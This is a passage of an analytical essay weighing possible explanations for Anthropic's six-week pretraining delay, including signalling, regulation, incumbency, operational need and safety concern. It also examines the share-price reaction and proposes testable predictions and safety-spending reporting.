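**A signal to rivals.** A company that wanted rivals to follow its example would choose a sacrifice they could see and let someone verify it. Anthropic announced the delay prominently and had evaluators in place who could check it. However, it announced the delay only on November 30, though it had planned to start pretraining that month. A company interested mainly in signalling would have done better to announce the halt at the start, when rivals had the most time to respond. It would probably also have said what it wanted rivals to do before it resumed.

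**Expected regulation.** Amodei presents the company's measures as first steps towards following his proposed law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the law's five parts, which include risk assessments before training, the power to block internal training runs, and a waiting period before one model can help to build the next. Proposing the rules can make a company's early safety work more likely to satisfy them. In the earlier regulatory example, raising the chance of such a match from 50 to 90 per cent would lower the threshold for investing early from 75 to about 42 per cent. Expected regulation explains the 14-day waiting period well, but it explains the six-week delay less well because no proposed rule required that delay.

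**Protection of incumbents.** Karpf argued in September, before the delay, that Anthropic was winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, partly because they would force other companies to adopt testing that Anthropic already did. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would prefer that the government enforce existing law more aggressively instead of letting the industry design its own rules.

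Amodei responds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also wants the new rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would limit the harm to start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer Karpf, because the competitors most able to overtake Anthropic are at the frontier too. Still, the charge fits the proposed law much better than it fits the delay. A company trying to protect its position would gain from giving its closest rivals six extra weeks only if the delay made a favourable law more likely.

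Anthropic may have needed the time anyway for operational reasons. A company with thousands of security flaws has commercial reasons to fix them before it creates its most valuable asset, and it may not have enough engineers to do both at once. Anthropic admits in the prospectus that it underestimated how much computing power it would need, so a shortage is also possible, but nothing shows that one caused this delay. This explanation is particularly hard to separate from concern about danger, because better security protects both the public and the company's investment.

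Concern about security, whether for the public's sake or the company's, fits the details best. The delay also counts somewhat against the view that competition erodes safety, because Anthropic slowed down while its rivals were close. But if the AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days is right, the concession was small enough that a company could make it for almost any reason. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not pace by itself. The delay proved him wrong if six weeks without pretraining, while other research continued, counts as pacing.

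### What the share price adds

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, which might mean that investors approved of the delay. They were up about 8 per cent at $98.85 in early trading (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). They closed at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent, so about half of the rise came later in the day. Investors usually react quickly to a simple announcement, so the later rise may have had other causes.

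Several things could explain the rise in Anthropic's shares. In a Korean market report, 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, notes that the Nasdaq index rose 1.45 per cent that day and that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4 per cent. Bargain hunters may have bought Anthropic's shares after they fell below their offer price the week before. Shares in the cybersecurity companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also rose, by 11.9 and 10.1 per cent, after Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in an encryption method. Investors who believed the Reuters report might have bought Anthropic's shares because its models looked more powerful, whatever they thought of the delay.

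Economists normally deal with such confounders by comparing a share's movement with what its usual relationship to the market would predict. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, too few to estimate that relationship. Subtracting the Nasdaq's rise leaves 14.4 percentage points to explain, while subtracting Alphabet's leaves 8.5. Neither figure separates the effect of the delay from that of the encryption news.

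Even a clean estimate would measure what investors believed, not why Anthropic acted. Investors might welcome a delay because they think it makes a ruinous accident less likely, expect regulation that favours Anthropic, or see the delay as proof that the model is remarkable.

### A better test

The explanations for Anthropic's delay lead to different expectations about what it will do next. An observer could write down those expectations now and check them on a fixed date, such as the end of March 2027.

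| Explanation | What to expect by the end of March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Concern about danger | Anthropic extends the delay if its security or alignment work is unfinished, even if a rival starts a larger training run |
| Signal to rivals | Anthropic lets evaluators confirm the halt publicly, and makes no further sacrifices if nobody responds |
| Expected regulation | Anthropic drops or weakens its voluntary measures if Congress loses interest in a law |
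| Protection of incumbents | Anthropic supports rules that burden challengers and resists limits that would slow the leader |
| Operational need | Training starts as soon as the staff and systems are ready, and later models face no similar delay |

The predictions have to be precise enough to be proved wrong. "Anthropic will not pace alone" is too vague because people could disagree about what counts as pacing, so a better prediction is "Anthropic will not halt pretraining for 30 days unless a rival does too."

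Researchers would also need comparable figures for safety spending. Each company could report quarterly what share of its computing power and staff time goes to safety work, using a common definition and an outside auditor. The definition could cover only work that the company would drop if it had no effect on safety, which would exclude ordinary product improvement. Auditors would sometimes find this hard to judge, but even an imperfect definition would be useful if it stayed the same each quarter. Reports should also give the start and end dates of safety tests, so that anyone could compare how long testing took before and after a rival's release.

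Finally, researchers should look for events that change one unknown and mostly don't affect the others. A rival's surprise release changes what a company knows about the capability gap. A court ruling or a postponed deadline changes what it expects from regulators. Bringing in embedded evaluators changes how soon rivals can learn about its progress. Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs in about a month apart, and other developers could serve as a comparison.

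Because there are few frontier developers, any one event provides limited evidence. Suppose an event affects one of four companies, and that company then increases its safety work more than the other three. If the event had no effect and each company was equally likely to have the largest increase, this would still happen a quarter of the time. The probability of predicting the right company by luck in three separate events would be one in 64. A convincing test therefore needs several events, with predictions recorded before each one.
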